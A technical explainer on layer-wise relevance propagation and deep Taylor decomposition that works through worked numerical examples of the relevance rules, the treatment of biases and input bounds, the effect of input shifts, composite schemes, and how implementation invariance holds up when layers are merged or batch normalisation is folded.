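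The workshop paper *Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks* gives the conditions for the z+ rule as positive inputs and a negative bias, which guarantee a root. As t goes from 0 to 1, every input with a positive weight shrinks to zero. At t = 1, neither the remaining contributions nor the bias can be positive, so the sum must reach zero at some t in this range, where all inputs are still non-negative.

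A positive bias can break this guarantee. If h₁ had a bias of 2, its sum would still be 1 when x₁ reached zero, and the search would have to continue to x₁ = −0.5. A ReLU in the layer below can't produce that value. Montavon and colleagues handle positive biases in pretrained networks by treating them as extra neurons that can receive relevance.

Other directions lead to other rules. Sixt and Landgraf list a direction for the γ rule, and the supplement by Montavon and colleagues has one for LRP-0. For h₁ they give the following:

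| Search direction | Root point | Messages to x₁ and x₂ | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁, 0) | (0.5, 1) | 3, 0 | z+ |
| (x₁, x₂) | (0, 0) | 4, −1 | LRP-0 |
| (2x₁, x₂) | (0.29, 0.57) | 3.43, −0.43 | γ = 1 |

If the unit has a bias, the second direction gives the version of LRP-0 that omits the bias from the denominator. Keeping the bias in the denominator corresponds to using the origin as the root point with the active unit's gradient, even though the unit's linear function equals b_j there instead of zero.

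All three root points are non-negative, so the domain of the inputs doesn't favour any of them. *Towards Novel Insights in Lattice Field Theory with Explainable Machine Learning* (Blücher, Kades and colleagues, 2020), which applies LRP in physics, likewise notes that the root point is not unique and that choosing one takes a further criterion. Distance, a natural criterion, doesn't select z+ here, because the root nearest to (2, 1) is (0.8, 1.6), which is 1.34 away, while the z+ root is 1.5 away. The nearest root leads to a different rule, which is mainly useful in the first layer. Montavon and colleagues search along a fixed segment because finding the nearest root within a restricted domain can be difficult in general. Of the three rules in the table, only z+ never produces negative messages, but that was a requirement from the start.

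### Repeating the step in deeper networks

Further down a deep network, a neuron's relevance no longer equals its activation, because it also depends on how the layers above use that activation. To continue the decomposition, Montavon and colleagues propose two "relevance models", simple functions that predict a neuron's relevance from the layer below.

The first is a small ReLU network trained to predict the relevance, with the relevances of the layer above as additional inputs. It conserves relevance only as far as its predictions are accurate.

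The second needs no training. It assumes that R_j = c_j x_j, where c_j is a positive constant. Samek and colleagues move the constant inside the ReLU,

R_j = max(0, Σ_i x_i w_ij c_j + b_j c_j),

and call the result a relevance neuron. It is a ReLU unit with rescaled weights and bias, so the z+ derivation applies to it. The constant c_j cancels in the shares, so there is no need to compute it.

For the step to repeat, R_i must also be an activation times a constant. The z+ rule gives

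R_i = x_i c_i, with c_i = Σ_j (w_ij)⁺ R_j / Σ_k x_k (w_kj)⁺.

The product form is exact, but c_i is not constant. Samek and colleagues argue that it depends only weakly on x_i, because the two nested sums dilute the effect of any one neuron. The argument relies on the z+ rule in the layer above, so every layer except the first must use that rule.

A small example shows what the approximation leaves out. Suppose the inputs of h₁ are themselves hidden units, x₁ = ReLU(u₁ + u₂) and x₂ = ReLU(u₂), and the network's input is u = (1, 1). Then x is (2, 1) as before, and we explain the output h₁ = 3. The z+ rule assigns a relevance of 3 to x₁ and none to x₂. Since u₁ and u₂ contribute equally to x₁, each receives 1.5.

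Without the approximation, the result is different. The root point for h₁ is (x₂/2, x₂), so the relevance of x₁ is 2(x₁ − x₂/2) = 2x₁ − x₂. In terms of the network's input, this relevance is 2u₁ + u₂, whose only non-negative root is the origin. Expanding there gives 2 to u₁ and 1 to u₂. The relevance model replaces 2x₁ − x₂ with 1.5x₁, which has the same value at this input but leaves out the fact that u₂ also lowers h₁ through x₂. In a wide layer, each neuron has less influence on c_i, but the influences of many neurons can still add up.

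On the deeper digit network, the sum of the relevances differed from the output by 6.0 on average with the trained model and by 0.0 with the training-free model. The training-free model's difference is zero because its shares add up to 1, so it is not evidence that relevance is proportional to activation. Montavon and colleagues judged the two sets of heatmaps similar in quality. They also applied the training-free version to two ImageNet classifiers, CaffeNet and GoogleNet, without changing the networks.

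In their supplement, they compare these maps with maps from the αβ rule and LRP-ε. The quality of the deep Taylor maps varied less between networks, while the best LRP parameters differed between settings. But the LRP maps were sharper and tended to assign very little relevance to irrelevant parts of the image.

### Which root points are valid

Sixt and Landgraf analyse the exact recursion, in which each layer's relevance is a function that the next step differentiates. They first show that the root point must lie in the same linear region as the input, where the gradient is constant and the first-order expansion is exact. Otherwise the gradient at the root point may have little to do with the gradient at the input, and the error has no bound.

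Applying the decomposition recursively does not enlarge the region available for root points. This can be proved by induction from the output down. At the top, the relevance is the output itself, so both have the same linear regions. In each lower layer, the relevance function contains the one above it, so a valid root point must also keep the layers above in their current linear region. This undermines one motive for working layer by layer, which was that root points would be easier to find than for the whole network. Linear regions also tend to be tiny in deep networks, since their number can grow exponentially with depth.

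Montavon and colleagues required non-positive biases partly so that the origin would always be a root. Sixt and Landgraf give a counterexample in which every bias is −1. The output at the origin is zero, but so is the gradient, so the origin is in a different linear region from any input with a positive output.

Their condition can be stricter than the expansion of a single neuron requires. At the input (3, 0.5) of the example network, h₁ is 5.5 and h₂ is off. The z+ root point for h₁ is (0.25, 0.5), where h₂ is on, so the root point lies outside the input's linear region of y₂. But when we explain y₂, the relevance of h₁ is h₁ itself, which is linear all the way to the root point, so the expansion is still exact. In deeper networks, a neuron's relevance also depends on which units above it are active, so a change of region can cause an error in more ways.

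### Constant and moving root points

The second result concerns root points that stay fixed when the layer's input changes slightly. In this case, the exact recursion gives

R_i(x) = R_i(x̃) + ∂y_c/∂x_i · (x_i − x̃_i).

Each message is a gradient multiplied by a distance, x_i − x̃_i. Inside a linear region the gradient is constant, and the derivative of the distance is 1 if the root point doesn't move. By the product rule, differentiating the relevance therefore reproduces the ordinary chain rule at each layer. If the root point is zero and the relevance there is zero, the decomposition reduces to Gradient×Input. The match between LRP-0 and Gradient×Input on ReLU networks without biases is a special case in which every root point is at the origin.

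Choosing a fixed root point for each linear region brings deep Taylor decomposition back to the gradient, although the method was meant to find something more stable. The choice would otherwise be reasonable, for example because it requires only one search per region.

If the root point depends on the layer's input, the derivative of the distance between them includes the derivative of the root point, which affects the relevance in the layer below. The theory restricts where the root point may be, but not how it changes with the input, so one can choose its derivative freely. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that this freedom is enough to justify any explanation.

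In the network with inputs u₁ and u₂, for example, every root of h₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ has the form (s, 2s), and the relevance of x₁ is 2(x₁ − s). The table lists four ways to let s depend on x. At the actual input, all four give the root point (0.5, 1) and the hidden relevances 3 and 0.

| s as a function of x | Relevance of x₁ | In terms of u | Map for u₁ and u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂/2 | 2x₁ − x₂ | 2u₁ + u₂ | (2, 1) |
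| x₁/4 | 1.5x₁ | 1.5u₁ + 1.5u₂ | (1.5, 1.5) |
| 1.5x₂ − 0.5x₁ | 3x₁ − 3x₂ | 3u₁ | (3, 0) |
| x₁ − 1.5x₂ | 3x₂ | 3u₂ | (0, 3) |

The last column uses the convention of Montavon and colleagues that a neuron with zero relevance, here x₂, passes on no relevance. All four maps are non-negative and add up to 3, so they satisfy both original requirements, but the third gives all the relevance to u₁ and the fourth gives it all to u₂.

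Montavon and colleagues fix a search direction for each rule, so the root point cannot be chosen freely. However, the z+ search direction leads to the first row, (2, 1), while the z+ rule gives the second, (1.5, 1.5). In a deep network, the rule therefore depends on the assumption that c_j is constant as well as on the choice of root point.

Smooth activation functions such as softplus would remove the boundaries between linear regions, but Sixt and Landgraf show that each step of the recursion then adds a higher derivative. A network with n layers therefore involves derivatives of order n, and it is unclear how these behave.

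### Experiments on root points and class sensitivity

Sixt and Landgraf tested whether the usual rules choose valid root points in a ReLU network with three layers of ten units, random weights and non-positive biases. They computed the root points of LRP-0, z+, the γ rule and the nearest-root rule for 1000 random inputs, and compared the network's gradient at each root point with its gradient at the input. Every rule chose some root points where the gradient was different. Under the γ rule with γ = 1, only 38.7% of the root points had the same gradient as the input, and 13.85% produced the same network output as the input, so those points can't account for that output.

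They did not train the network, arguing that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. The experiment shows that the rules don't guarantee root points in the right region, but not how much this degrades the maps of trained networks. A test based on the whole network's gradient may also reject root points that are valid for a single neuron.

Their second experiment concerns a practical problem with z+. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf had earlier found, in *When Explanations Lie*, that the maps of many modified backpropagation methods do not depend on the parameters of later layers. Each z+ step multiplies the relevances by a matrix without negative entries, and a product of many such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1. A rank-1 matrix gives a map with the same proportions whatever relevances enter it, so the maps differ only in scale, and scaling them for display removes that difference.

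Arras, Osman and Samek had found that z+ picked out the right objects in CLEVR, a dataset of questions about images of simple shapes. They suggested that the problem might mainly affect very deep networks. Sixt and Landgraf trained the same type of network to 93.47% accuracy and compared 1000 maps for the correct answer with maps for a wrong answer and for a different question. Changing the answer made no visible difference to the maps, but changing the question moved the relevance to other objects.

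They attribute this to the network's architecture, which attaches an encoding of the question to every pair of image locations. Locations that match the question produce stronger activations and so receive more relevance, regardless of which answer the map is meant to explain. A z+ map can therefore highlight the right object without explaining why the network chose its answer.

### What the theory still justifies

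For a single layer of ReLU units with summed outputs, non-negative inputs and non-positive biases, the z+ rule is an exact expansion at a known root point. Other expansions are also valid, but this one is preferred because relevance is required to be non-negative. In deeper networks, deriving the rule also requires the constant-c_j approximation, and the theory does not bound the resulting error.

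Some claims about LRP go further than this. Sixt and Landgraf quote a 2022 overview, co-written by Samek, as saying that the method's theoretical underpinning makes it trustworthy and robust. The propositions remove this argument for trusting z+ maps, though they don't show that the maps are wrong. Properties that follow directly from the share formula, such as conservation and continuity when a ReLU switches on, still hold because they don't depend on the Taylor argument.

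The developers of the method had already noticed some of the practical problems. According to Sixt and Landgraf, a 2018 review by Montavon, Samek and Müller recommends using few fully connected layers, so that relevance does not lose its connection to the predicted concept. A 2019 overview replaces z+ throughout the network with a mixture of LRP-0, LRP-ε and the γ rule, chosen according to the properties of each layer and which explanation the user finds most understandable. This may produce better maps, but the choice of rule is again a matter of judgement, as it was before deep Taylor decomposition.

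PatternAttribution (Kindermans et al., 2018) instead learns the root points from data. That gives a principled reason for choosing one root point over another, but Sixt and colleagues found that its maps were also independent of the parameters of later layers. Sixt and Landgraf see no way to repair the theory. They recommend methods with a simpler justification, such as testing which information can be deleted from the input without changing the output.

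## Where relevance ends: input rules, biases and zero inputs

Relevance stops at anything that has no neurons below it. These end points are the biases and the inputs, which are pixels in an image classifier and token and position embeddings in a language model. Treating the end points differently can change a relevance map as much as changing the rule in the hidden layers.

### Why the first layer needs its own rule

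Hidden ReLU activations are never negative and have no fixed upper limit. Pixel values have a lower and an upper limit, and standardising them (subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation) makes many of them negative. For example, if pixel values run from 0 to 1 with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, the standardised values run from −2 to 2, and zero stands for mid-grey instead of black.

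Samek and colleagues point out that the αβ and γ rules assume positive inputs, so they suit most convolutional layers but not the first. The deep Taylor derivation of the z+ rule fails there too. For example, if h₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ and the standardised input is (1, −1), the contributions are 2 and 1. The z+ search shrinks x₁ to zero, but this leaves h₁ at 1, so the search never reaches a root. The formula still assigns 2/3 of the relevance to x₁ and 1/3 to x₂, but x₂ receives its share because it is darker than average, and a pixel of exactly average brightness can never receive any relevance.

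Montavon and colleagues therefore use z+ in every layer except the first. For that layer they derive two other rules that make different assumptions about the possible inputs.

### The w² and z^B rules

Both rules follow from the deep Taylor share v_i w_ij / Σ_k v_k w_kj, where v is the search direction. If the inputs can be any real numbers, the search can go to the nearest root. The shortest path to the points where a neuron's sum is zero runs along its weight vector, so v_i = w_ij. This gives the **w² rule**:

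K_ij = w_ij² / Σ_k w_kj².

These shares are the same for every image, so the input affects the map only through the relevances R_j of the first hidden layer. Montavon and colleagues compare the rule to an older measure of input importance that uses the absolute values of the weights. That measure gives one ranking for the whole network, whereas the w² map is specific to each image because it depends on the R_j.

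If each input must lie between a lower bound l_i and an upper bound h_i, the nearest root may be an impossible image. At (2, 2.9), for instance, the nearest root of h₁ is (1.56, 3.12), which is out of range if the upper bound is 3. The **z^B rule** searches toward the corner of the allowed box where the neuron's sum is smallest. At this corner, every input with a positive weight is at its lower bound and every input with a negative weight is at its upper bound. If l_i ≤ 0 ≤ h_i and the bias is not positive, no term of the sum is positive there, so the search must meet a root on the way. Inserting the direction into the general formula gives

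K_ij = (x_i w_ij − l_i (w_ij)⁺ − h_i (w_ij)⁻) / Σ_k (x_k w_kj − l_k (w_kj)⁺ − h_k (w_kj)⁻).

The numerator equals (x_i − l_i) w_ij for a positive weight and (h_i − x_i) |w_ij| for a negative one, so it is never negative. Each input therefore receives relevance in proportion to the size of its weight times its distance from the value that would minimize the neuron's activation.

A third option, the **flat rule**, ignores both weights and inputs. Each of the M_j inputs of neuron j receives the share 1/M_j.

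In the example network at (2, 1), applying the z+ rule in the upper layer gives h₁ a relevance of 5 and h₂ none, so only the weights into h₁ (2 and −1) matter for the last step. The table uses bounds of 0 and 3 for z^B.

| First-layer rule | Search direction for h₁ | Root point | Relevance of x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | 6.67, −1.67 |
| z+ | (2, 0) | (0.5, 1) | 5, 0 |
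| w² | (2, −1) | (0.8, 1.6) | 4, 1 |
| z^B | (2, −2) | (1, 2) | 3.33, 1.67 |
| flat | (0.5, −1) | (1.25, 2.5) | 2.5, 2.5 |

For z^B, the numerators are (2 − 0) × 2 = 4 and (3 − 1) × 1 = 2, so the shares are 2/3 and 1/3.

All five root points lie on the line x₂ = 2x₁, where h₁ is zero. The further out a root point lies, the more relevance x₂ receives. Samek and colleagues list the flat rule as one that deep Taylor decomposition does not cover, but the search direction 1/w_ij produces the flat rule with a root point inside the bounds.

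The input x₂ lowers h₁, yet w², z^B and flat all give it positive relevance. Under z^B, the relevance is positive because x₂ is 1 when it could have been 3, which would have lowered h₁ further. If x₂ were 3, z^B would give it zero relevance, but w² would still give it a fifth of the relevance of h₁. Under w², the positive value therefore only shows that h₁ has relevance and a sizeable weight on x₂.

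The z^B rule needs correct bounds. If someone rescales images to the range from 0 to 3 but leaves the upper bound at 255, the numerators become 4 and 254, and x₂ receives 4.92 of the 5 units of relevance. The two relevances still sum to 5, so a conservation check won't detect the error.

Montavon and colleagues compared the two derived rules, w² and z^B, on their digit images, whose pixels run from −0.5 for black to 1.5 for white. With one hidden layer, both rules conserved the output and gave no pixel negative relevance. Both produced blurred maps, but the z^B maps aligned well with the strokes, while the w² maps were slightly misaligned. Judging by the formulas, this is probably because the w² rule splits a neuron's relevance without using the pixels' values.

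### What the flat rule is for

In the example network, the flat rule gives both inputs a relevance of 2.5, and it would give them equal relevance whatever their values and whatever the output. The rule spreads relevance equally over the inputs of every fully connected layer, where each neuron receives all the inputs. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, call the rule unsuitable for such layers.

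In a convolutional layer, each neuron receives input from only a small window, so the flat rule still preserves location. Suppose one neuron receives pixels 1 and 2, and another receives pixels 2 and 3. If the neurons have relevances of 5 and 0, the pixels receive 2.5, 2.5 and 0. The map shows which pixels feed the relevant neuron, but not how much each contributed to its activation. Samek and colleagues recommend the rule for this purpose, and for lowering the resolution of a map. The rule also tends to give more relevance to pixels that are in more windows. If both neurons have a relevance of 1, the pixels receive 0.5, 1 and 0.5.

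### Biases as an end point

A rule can leave a bias's share of the relevance with the bias or pass it on to the inputs. The table compares three common treatments, adding equal spreading to the earlier LRP-0 comparison, in which h₁ has a bias of +1 and y₁ = 7.

| Treatment of the bias | Relevance of x₁ and x₂ | Relevance of the bias | What adds up to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep its share visible | 10, −5 | 2 | Inputs and biases together |
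| Spread its share equally over the inputs | 11, −4 | none | Inputs alone |
| Leave it out of the denominator | 12.67, −5.67 | none | Inputs alone |

The first treatment satisfies conservation only when the total includes the biases' share of the relevance. Gibaru and Nyiri track this share, so they can measure how much of the output each rule assigns to the biases.

Spreading the bias equally over the inputs changes each input's share to (z_ij + b_j/M_j) / z_j. The shares sum to 1 wherever z_j is not zero, so the inputs alone account for the output. However, an input can then receive relevance without contributing anything. In a hidden layer, even an inactive ReLU unit receives some relevance and passes it on to its own inputs.

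Leaving the bias out has the same effect as spreading its share in proportion to the contributions. Here, the bias's 2 units split into 2 × 4/3 = 2.67 for x₁ and 2 × (−1/3) = −0.67 for x₂, which accounts for the difference from the first row. Inactive units still get nothing. The relevances of the inputs alone sum to the output, unless the contributions to a neuron with relevance add up to zero. In the extreme case, all inputs are zero and the bias alone activates the neuron. Equal spreading then assigns the whole output to the inputs. With the bias left out, the shares are 0/0, which count as 0, and the relevance disappears. Reporting the bias's share separately assigns all the relevance to the bias, and only this result matches what activated the neuron.

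The w², z^B and flat formulas leave out the bias. A negative bias has already reduced the neuron's activation, and the inputs divide the neuron's relevance. A positive bias can leave z^B, like z+, without a root within the bounds. For pretrained networks, Montavon and colleagues therefore add max(0, b_j) to the denominators of both rules, which assigns a share of the relevance to a positive bias. With the bias of +1, z+ at the output assigns all 7 units of relevance to h₁. z^B then assigns 4 to x₁, 2 to x₂ and 1 to the bias. Without the added term, x₁ would receive 4.67 and x₂ would receive 2.33.

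### Zero inputs

LRP-0, LRP-ε, z+, αβ and γ all multiply by x_i, so an input of zero receives no relevance unless the rule spreads bias relevance over it. This matters when absence is evidence. For example, a gap on the left distinguishes a 3 from an 8, but if black is 0, these rules can't mark the black pixels in the gap. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker et al., 2017) repeats an earlier objection that multiplying by the input unjustifiably restricts attribution to nonzero inputs.

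At the input (2, 0), the example network has h₁ = 4, h₂ = 0 and y₁ = 8. Raising x₂ to 1 would lower y₁ to 5, so the zero supports the output. With z+ at the output, h₁ receives all 8 units, and the first-layer rules then give

- LRP-0 and z+: (8, 0)
- z^B: (4.57, 3.43)
- w²: (6.4, 1.6)
- flat: (4, 4)

Under z^B with a lower bound of 0, a black pixel receives relevance only from neurons that have a negative weight on it, which a brighter pixel would inhibit. The w² and flat rules also give relevance to black pixels, but they would give white pixels in the same positions the same shares. High relevance over a dark area in a w² or flat map therefore does not show that the darkness mattered.

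Whether a zero input should receive relevance depends on what zero encodes. In a vector of word counts, zero means the word is absent, and users often want a map of the words that are present. In a standardised photograph, the zero-valued pixels that receive nothing are mid-grey, and there is rarely a reason to exclude them.

### Shifting the inputs

Kindermans and colleagues change what a zero input encodes without changing the function. They add a constant vector m to every input and replace each first-layer bias b with b − Σ_i w_i m_i. The added terms cancel, so each first-layer neuron's sum stays the same, as do all activations, outputs and gradients.

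In the example network, subtract 2 from both inputs. The input (2, 1) becomes (0, −1), and the biases of h₁ and h₂ become 2 and 4:

- h₁ = ReLU(2 × 0 − (−1) + 2) = 3
- h₂ = ReLU(−0 + 3 × (−1) + 4) = 1

The output y₁ is still 5, and LRP-0 still gives the hidden units 6 and −1. In the last step, h₁ sends 0 to x₁, 2 to x₂ and 4 to its bias, and h₂ sends 0 to x₁, 3 to x₂ and −4 to its bias. The inputs receive (0, 5) instead of (10, −5), so x₂ now accounts for the whole output instead of counting against it. Relevance is conserved in both cases.

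Because LRP-0 equals Gradient×Input here, a shift of m_i = s_i/g_i − x_i produces any desired map s for one particular input, wherever the output's derivative g_i is not zero. The shift in the example above is the solution for s = (0, 5). Kindermans and colleagues used the same idea to build a shift that would give a chosen digit image an attribution map showing a hand-drawn cat.

Another experiment tested a constant shift in the input, using handwritten digits. One network, with three layers of 1024 ReLU units, received pixel values between 0 and 1, and its shifted copy received values between −1 and 0. Both classified 98.3% of the digits correctly. Gradient×Input and LRP with a root point at zero gave different maps for the two networks. The plain gradient gave identical maps because it does not multiply by the input.

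Under a constant shift of the input, the attributions from Integrated Gradients changed with a zero baseline but not with a black image as the baseline, because black shifted with the data. Under a checkerboard-shaped shift, they changed with the black baseline too, because that baseline had the same value at every pixel and the shift did not. Of the methods with a reference point, only PatternAttribution, which learns its root points from the data, gave unchanged attributions under both shifts.

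In LRP, the problem arises only in the last step. The two networks have the same hidden activations and the same weights above them, so their hidden relevances are also the same. A first-layer rule that does not depend on the position of zero therefore removes the problem. With z+ above the first layer, the rules behave as follows.

| First-layer rule | Original network | Shifted network |
|---|---|---|
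| LRP-0, bias share visible | (6.67, −1.67) | (0, 1.67), bias 3.33 |
| z+, bias share visible | (5, 0) | (0, 1.67), bias 3.33 |
| z^B, bounds shifted to −2 and 1 | (3.33, 1.67) | (3.33, 1.67) |
| w² | (4, 1) | (4, 1) |
| flat | (2.5, 2.5) | (2.5, 2.5) |

The z^B rule depends on the inputs only through their distances to the bounds, so it is invariant to input shifts if the bounds move with the inputs, pixel by pixel if necessary. The invariance also requires leaving the bias out of the denominator. If the denominator included max(0, b_j), the inputs of the shifted network would receive relevance 2.5 and 1.25, and the bias would receive 1.25.

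PatternAttribution is invariant to a constant shift of the inputs for a similar reason. Its share for input i is w_i a_i, where the vector a is computed from the covariance between the inputs and the neuron's output, which a constant shift does not change. For a linear neuron whose inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a is proportional to w, and PatternAttribution reduces to the w² rule.

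Kindermans and colleagues treat invariance to such shifts as a requirement for reliable attribution. The changed map can also be seen as correct, but relative to a different zero. LRP-0 returns the terms of the active linear function, which measure each input's effect relative to zero, so their meaning changes when zero moves from black to white. On either view, a user can't interpret the map without knowing how the inputs were encoded. Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalising the data as a partial remedy. If both pipelines subtract the mean, a constant shift disappears before it reaches the network, though other transformations may still cause problems.

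### Composite schemes

The first-layer rule is usually one part of a scheme that assigns rules by depth. Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe a pattern that had become common practice by 2019 and call it LRP-CMP, for "composite":

- LRP-0, or LRP-ε with a small ε, in the fully connected layers near the output
- the αβ rule, usually with α = 1 or α = 2, in the convolutional layers
- the flat rule or z^B in the input layer, with the option of extending the flat rule to several of the lowest layers

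A composite is meant to avoid both the noise of LRP-0 and the weak class dependence of αβ maps. It uses a rule that keeps the signs of the contributions near the output, where the classes separate, and a noise-resistant rule further down. Samek and colleagues add that the effect of a single pixel is hard to isolate through many convolutional layers. They consider it more practical to assign relevance to groups of pixels, and say that favouring positive contributions encourages this.

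The example network can use only two rules, one at the output and one at the first layer. With LRP-0 at the output, the hidden relevances are (6, −1) for y₁ and (3, 1) for y₂. The first-layer rule then determines how much of this difference between y₁ and y₂ reaches the inputs.

| First-layer rule | Map for y₁ | Map for y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| z+ | (6, −1) | (3, 1) |
| w² | (4.7, 0.3) | (2.5, 1.5) |
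| z^B | (3.75, 1.25) | (2.25, 1.75) |
| flat | (2.5, 2.5) | (2, 2) |

Only the z+ rule still shows x₂ as evidence against y₁. Under w² and z^B, the positive relevance that x₂ receives through h₁ outweighs the negative relevance it receives through h₂. The flat rule removes the difference between the classes because this layer is fully connected.

In a convolutional network, the flat rule instead controls how coarse the map is. Kohlbrenner and colleagues use VGG-16 to explain the classes "Tiger Cat" and "Bernese Mountain Dog" for one photograph. Without the flat rule, the composite map for the cat highlights local features such as its fur pattern. When the flat rule covers all the convolutional and pooling layers, the map shows only the cat's general location. They liken this extreme case to Class Activation Mapping, which computes a coarse map at the last convolutional layer and enlarges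 it to the size of the image. The two maps that use the flat rule in at most three layers change with the class, and so does the coarse map. LRP-0 and αβ, when either is used throughout the network, highlight much the same areas for cat and dog.

Other researchers combine the rules differently. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) uses explanations to find classifiers that rely on artefacts in their training data. It applies LRP-ε near the output, the γ rule in the middle and z^B near the input. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), on convolutional networks in geoscience, treats composites with and without a flat rule in the lowest layers as two separate methods. *Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (2021) introduces Zennit, a PyTorch library intended to make the many LRP rules accessible and easy to customise. "LRP" in a paper's methods section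 can therefore refer to different computations, and reproducing a map requires the rule for each layer, the input bounds and the treatment of biases.

Sixt and Landgraf accept that the composite avoids the class insensitivity of z+, but object that it relies on particular properties of convolutional networks. Samek and colleagues also see limits to the composite. LRP-ε worked well on a convolutional network for text, and on the network that answers questions about CLEVR images, z+ throughout scored better than a composite of αβ and LRP-ε. For an unfamiliar ReLU network, they suggest starting with z+ in every hidden layer, since it has no parameters to set. If the task offers an objective measure of explanation quality, they recommend searching over combinations of rules as one would over other hyperparameters.

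## Two networks that compute the same function

Two networks can return the same output for every input and still differ inside, for example because one has an extra linear layer. Since LRP works through a network layer by layer, it may give them different relevance maps. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, consider this a fundamental weakness. Their axiom of implementation invariance requires an attribution method to give identical attributions for any two networks with equal outputs for all inputs.

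They argue that attribution means assigning credit for the output to the inputs, a definition that doesn't mention the implementation. They add the practical reason that a network with more parameters than it needs can represent the same function with several sets of weights, and that the initialisation may determine which set training reaches.

### LRP-0 on equivalent ReLU networks

The counterexample that Sundararajan and colleagues give for LRP and DeepLIFT is a pair of small networks:

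- f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The expressions inside the outer ReLUs differ only when x₁ is below 1, where both outputs are zero, so f and g are the same function. At the input (3, 1), both equal 1. The table uses a baseline of zero for the last two methods.

| Method | Map for f | Map for g |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0, bias in the denominator | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
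| LRP-0, bias left out | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| z+ | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale rule) | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| Integrated Gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |

Sundararajan and colleagues cite the version of LRP used by Binder and colleagues, whose formula leaves the bias out of the denominator. This omission causes the disagreement. The bias of −1 enters f at the last unit, so leaving it out halves the relevance of both inputs. In g it enters at the unit that receives only x₁, so leaving it out changes only the relevance of x₁.

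With the bias in the denominator, LRP-0 gives the same input relevances for any two networks of linear, ReLU and max-pooling units that compute the same function. This is because LRP-0 equals Gradient×Input on such networks, and the gradient at a given input depends only on the function. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) repeats the claim that LRP violates implementation invariance, without distinguishing between its rules.

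There are exceptions at isolated inputs. The network ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x) + 1 computes the function y = x. At x = 1 both ReLUs output zero, so LRP-0 assigns the whole output to the final bias. For a single linear unit computing y = x, it would assign the whole output to x.

### Merging two linear layers

The rules differ most clearly when one linear layer directly follows another. Suppose the first computes h_j = Σ_i x_i a_ij and the second computes y_k = Σ_j h_j c_jk. A single layer with the weights w_ik = Σ_j a_ij c_jk computes the same outputs. If the outputs hold relevances R_k, LRP-0 through both layers gives input i

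R_i = Σ_j (x_i a_ij / h_j) Σ_k (h_j c_jk / y_k) R_k = Σ_k (x_i Σ_j a_ij c_jk / y_k) R_k = Σ_k (x_i w_ik / y_k) R_k,

which is LRP-0 on the merged layer. The intermediate value h_j cancels as long as it isn't zero. Biases don't change the argument if they stay in the denominators, and the merged bias receives the total that the separate biases received. The proof makes no assumption about how the layers above computed R_k, so it also covers two adjacent LRP-0 layers inside a composite.

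For a numerical check, let h₁ = 2x₁ − x₂, h₂ = x₂ and y = h₁ + h₂. The merged layer computes y = 2x₁. At x = (1, 1), both hidden units equal 1 and y equals 2.

| Rule | Through both layers | After merging |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | (0.67, 0) | (1.33, 0) |
| γ = 1 | (1.33, 0.67) | (2, 0) |
| z+ | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| αβ, α = 2 and β = 1 | (4, 2) | (4, 0) |

The input x₂ lowers h₁ and raises h₂ by the same amount, so it has no effect on y. Under LRP-0, its relevances of −1 through h₁ and 1 through h₂ cancel. The z+ rule discards the negative contribution at h₁ before the two paths meet, so only the positive relevance remains. Merging the two layers adds up the weights first, which leaves x₂ with a weight of zero. In the two-layer form, z+ therefore also violates another axiom that Sundararajan and colleagues list, that a variable must get zero attribution if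 the function does not depend on it.

The two forms can disagree when an h_j is zero. At x = (1, 2), h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 2. LRP-0 through both layers sends all the relevance through h₂ and gives (0, 2), whereas the merged layer gives (2, 0). If x₂ is 1.99 instead, both forms give (2, 0).

Neurons whose contributions cancel can change a z+ map almost arbitrarily. If we add two units to the network y = x₁, each computing 9x₂, and the output adds one and subtracts the other, y still equals x₁. But at (1, 1), z+ now assigns a relevance of only 0.1 to x₁ and 0.9 to x₂. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) demonstrates this on VGG19, an image classifier, in a setting where some image regions have no connection to the class score. An inserted layer collects the activations from those regions in two neurons whose contributions cancel. The outputs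 don't change, but z+ assigns almost all the relevance to the disconnected regions. The evidence is a set of heatmaps from a deliberately constructed network, so it shows that this can happen with z+, not that it happens in ordinary training.

### Folding batch normalisation

Many convolutional networks contain linear layers that someone could merge. A batch normalisation layer standardises each unit's values during training, then applies a learned scale and shift. After training, the mean and standard deviation are constants, so the layer computes

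v_j = s_j u_j + c_j,

where u_j = Σ_i x_i w_ij + b_j is the output of the preceding linear layer, s_j is the learned scale divided by the standard deviation, and c_j is the learned shift minus s_j times the mean. (Layer normalisation, which transformers use, takes its mean and standard deviation from the current input, so this does not apply to it.) Folding replaces the two layers with one that has the weights s_j w_ij and the bias s_j b_j + c_j.

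This is a case of layer merging, so LRP-0 gives the same result whether or not the normalisation is folded into the linear layer. The normalisation step passes on the share s_j u_j / v_j, and the linear layer passes on x_i w_ij / u_j. Their product is s_j x_i w_ij / v_j, which is the share in the folded layer. This requires that u_j isn't zero and that the denominator includes c_j.

The relevances from rules that treat positive and negative contributions separately can change completely if the scale is negative. Let u = 2x₁ − x₂ and v = −u. At x = (1, 3), u = −1 and v = 1, and we place a relevance of 1 on v. The αβ row uses Gibaru and Nyiri's repaired version, which conserves relevance when all contributions have the same sign.

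| Rule | Separate normalisation layer | Folded |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (−2, 3) | (−2, 3) |
| γ = 1 | (4, −3) | (−0.5, 1.5) |
| z+ | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
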